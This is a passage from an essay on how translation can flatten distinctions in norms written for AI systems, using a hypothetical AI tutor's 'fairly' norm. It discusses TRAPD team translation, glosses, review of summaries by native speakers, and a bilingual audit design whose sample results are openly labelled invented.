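A language model might do some of this work. Metheney and Yehle (2024), in *Exploring the Potential Role of Generative AI in the TRAPD Procedure*, gave ChatGPT 282 English survey questions and asked what would be hard to translate, in general or for readers in Spain or mainland China. They also wrote some deliberately awkward questions, such as "How many peers do you have at work?", because "peers" has no consistent meaning across cultures. ChatGPT gave useful warnings, including about concepts that don't exist in the target language. But the prompt asked for up to five difficulties, which may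 lead a model to list some for any question, so someone has to sort the real problems from the rest. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are old, and newer models may give better warnings.

### Team translation

Survey researchers have worked on this problem longer than AI companies have. Their standard method is TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation). *The TRAPD method for survey translation* describes the steps the European Values Study used for its 2017 questionnaire. The table follows those steps and adds an invented question about whether the AI tutor divides its time "fairly".

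| Step | What the team does | What could happen to "fairly" |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Two or more translators work independently | One writes *ta* and the other *mo* |
| Review | The translators and a reviewer compare drafts | They see that they can't choose without knowing what the authors meant |
| Adjudication | An adjudicator checks the result against the original and approves it | She asks the authors, who meant need, and approves *mo* |
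| Pretest | A small group answers the questions | Respondents say whether equal time would satisfy the word |
| Documentation | The team records its decisions and problems | Later readers learn that *ta* was also possible |

The two independent drafts help most with flattening. A single translator might pick *ta* without noticing that there was a choice, and back-translation could easily miss the problem. The *Guidelines* say that back-translation is no longer consistent with the research. For the pretest, organisers can use cognitive testing, which the Washington Group's *Translation Guidelines* describe as a way to learn how respondents understand a question. On the European Social Survey, an outside company also verifies the national translations.

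The translation of a single word can affect survey results, even when the word isn't a moral one. In an example from the *Guidelines*, five surveys in China, Germany, Sweden and the US asked people to rate their health. Translators had rendered the option "fair" inconsistently, which changed the distribution of answers and made the countries harder to compare.

Mohler, Dorer and colleagues say that team translation costs no more than other approaches, because someone has to check a lone translator's work anyway, and that translation is a very small part of a survey's budget. That is plausible for a questionnaire, which a team translates once and interviewers use thousands of times, but in a deliberation every participant's answer needs translating. If 1,000 people answer one open question in seven languages, each answer needs six translations. Two translators who each spent two minutes on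 every translation would work a combined 400 hours before anyone reviewed the results, and the deliberation would be over long before then.

TRAPD can therefore reduce the loss in the questions, the briefing and the final norm, but not in live discussion. Organisers still have to decide which languages to translate these texts into. The European Social Survey requires a translation into any language that is the first language of at least 5% of a country's population. Only two or three languages would meet that threshold worldwide.

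Correcting a translation can also make answers harder to compare between rounds when a consultation repeats its questions. In the World Values Survey, new translations in later rounds made it impossible to follow trends in some countries. If organisers discover after three rounds that "fairly" should have been translated as *mo*, they have to choose between correcting the question and keeping it comparable with earlier rounds.

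When a language has no equivalent concept, the *Guidelines* tell translators to find the best approximation and record that it isn't exact. *Documenting Survey Translation* (Behr et al., 2020) treats such records as part of the method. The records help researchers interpret the data later, but a model given only the finished norm won't have them.

### Keeping the word and adding a gloss

Organisers can leave the term untranslated and briefly explain it within the norm. South African lawyers have done something similar with *ubuntu*. The tutoring norm might read, "The tutor should divide its time in a way that is *mo* (giving each pupil what she needs, even if others get less)."

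To write a gloss for *mo*, bilingual participants would first collect cases that distinguish it from its nearest English equivalents. Someone would then draft the gloss, and people who use the word would check whether applying it gives the right verdict in those cases. From then on, the gloss has to accompany the norm, including in any text the model receives.

The gloss keeps the distinction but makes the norm about three times as long as "The tutor should divide its time fairly." A specification with 20 glossed terms would be tiring to read, and a participant voting on a phone might skip the brackets and assume *mo* just means "fair". No published study seems to have tested whether glosses change how people vote.

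Glosses also give influence to whoever writes them. Suppose a gifted pupil is doing well but would learn a great deal from extra lessons. "What she needs" suggests that an AI tutor can leave her alone, while "what would help her most" suggests that it should teach her more. Either could pass for a translation of *mo*, and English readers couldn't tell that the translator had settled the question. The same concern applies to Doerr's political translators. Participants who speak the language could vote on the gloss, but this takes time and may reveal that they disagree about what *mo* means.

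### Showing the original

Publishing the original beside each translation takes little extra work, because a platform already has both texts and only needs to show them together and include both in the data it releases. Kalampokis and colleagues want to go further, with systems that explain the choices a model made when translating and summarising. Readers could learn from such an explanation, for example, that *mo* had no exact equivalent, but a model might also give a convincing reason for a bad choice.

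The original helps only people who can read it. If one voter in 20 knows the author's language, the chance that at least one of 40 voters could spot a mistranslation is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%.

If only one voter in 500 knows the language, the chance falls to about 8%. The remedy works worst for small languages, which also tend to get the worst machine translations. Organisers could partly correct this by paying bilingual readers to check translations for those languages first.

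Publishing originals can also reveal who wrote them. If only one participant writes in Ganda, a neighbour may recognise her from her phrasing and the few details she gives. Organisers could release such texts only to researchers, but then the other voters could not check the translations against the originals.

### Having native speakers review the summary

A summary needs a different check, because a reviewer has to look for what is missing as well as what is wrong. A native speaker needs to see more than the finished text to do this. If she reads only that people want a fair tutor, she has no reason to suspect that some of them distinguished *ta* from *mo*.

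She needs a random sample of the original answers in her language. For each answer, she records whether the summary includes its main point and whether its author would accept the wording. If 3% of the answers make the distinction, a sample of 50 has a 78% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 100 has a 95% chance. Checking 100 short answers at a minute each would take less than two hours.

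The native speakers who revised the peacebuilders' statements could have restored some of the discarded ones if they had checked those as well. But reviewers have their own opinions about tutoring and may restore a point mainly because they agree with it. This would be easier to notice if two people worked separately, as in TRAPD.

### An audit of one word

These remedies are too expensive to apply to every term, but an audit can identify the terms that need them. In the audit, bilingual participants judge the same cases under the original norm and under its translation, and the auditors look for verdicts that change.

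For example, a translator has rendered the norm "The tutor must divide its time in a way that is *mo*" as "The tutor must divide its time fairly." The auditors recruit 300 native speakers of the language of *ta* and *mo* who also know English well. Each participant reads short descriptions of what a tutor did and says whether it complied with the norm. The descriptions stay in the participants' first language, and only the norm changes. This should limit the foreign-language effect and prevent errors in translating the descriptions from affecting the result.

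People sometimes change their minds even when the wording stays the same, so the auditors need to know how often. They test everyone twice, two weeks apart. A randomly chosen 100 people see the original norm both times, another 100 see the English norm both times, and the remaining 100 see one version each time, half of them starting with the English. Write *d* for the share of people whose verdict changes. The change that the translation adds is

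excess = *d*(original, English) − ½[*d*(original, original) + *d*(English, English)].

Taking the average of the two same-language groups has a mathematical justification. Let *p* be the chance that someone says "complied" under the original norm, and *q* the chance under the English one. If she answers afresh each time, her chance of changing is 2*p*(1 − *p*) with the original twice, 2*q*(1 − *q*) with the English twice, and *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) with one of each. Putting these into the formula gives

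excess = (*p* − *q*)².

The excess is zero for someone who is equally likely to say "complied" under both versions, even if her answers are erratic. If people remember their earlier answers, the same-language groups will look too consistent and the excess will be too high, so the auditors wait two weeks and shuffle the cases.

All the results below are invented, including the rates of ordinary inconsistency. The last column gives an approximate 95% margin of error.

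| What the tutor did | Changed, original twice | Changed, English twice | Changed, one of each | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave everyone equal time, though one pupil had fallen behind | 10% | 12% | 41% | 30 points (± 11) |
| Gave that pupil twice as much time as the others | 8% | 14% | 22% | 11 points (± 9) |
| Ignored a pupil because of her foreign name | 4% | 6% | 6% | 1 point (± 6) |

The translation works for the pupil with the foreign name, since both versions clearly forbid ignoring her, but it fails on the question of equal time. Of the 41 people who changed their verdict, 37 said that the tutor broke the original norm but complied with the English one, and only four said the reverse. One word in the translation therefore raised the share of people who judged that the tutor complied from 15% to 48%.

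The double-time case is different. Suppose 12 people moved one way and 10 the other. The share who said "complied" would barely change, so a poll would miss the problem, but people changed their answers between the two versions more often than ordinary inconsistency would explain. "Fairly" may simply be vaguer than *mo*. The margin is nine points, so the auditors should repeat this case before relying on it.

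A large excess shows that the translation changed people's verdicts, but a mistranslation would also change them. To establish flattening, the auditors also need to show that English merges two concepts. They ask another group of speakers whether a tutor who gives equal time complies with a norm that uses *ta*, and 96% say yes, compared with 15% for *mo*. If the translator also renders *ta* as "fairly", one English sentence stands for two norms with opposite verdicts. That would count as flattening if the excess is also clearly above zero. If the translator had written "equally" for *ta*, the audit would still have found a poor translation of *mo*, but no merger.

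A small excess would be less conclusive. Bilingual people may read "fairly" and think of *mo*, because they know what the translator meant. Someone who speaks only English can't do that, so she may misunderstand a norm that passed the audit. The auditors could give her the norm and the same cases in English, but if her verdicts differed, they would have to work out whether she understood the norm differently or had different views about teaching.

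The auditors can use the same test to check a revised translation. Suppose the translator replaces "fairly" with "according to what each pupil needs", and the auditors repeat the equal-time case with new participants. If the excess falls from 30 points to 2, with a similar margin of error, they could reasonably adopt the new wording and keep the gloss for terms that no short English phrase can convey accurately.

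With ten-minute sittings, the main test takes 100 hours of participants' time, which costs €1,500 at €15 an hour, excluding recruitment and staff. Testing each of ten terms separately in six languages would cost €90,000. The auditors could reduce this by testing several terms in one sitting and by starting with the words that most affect the norm's verdicts.
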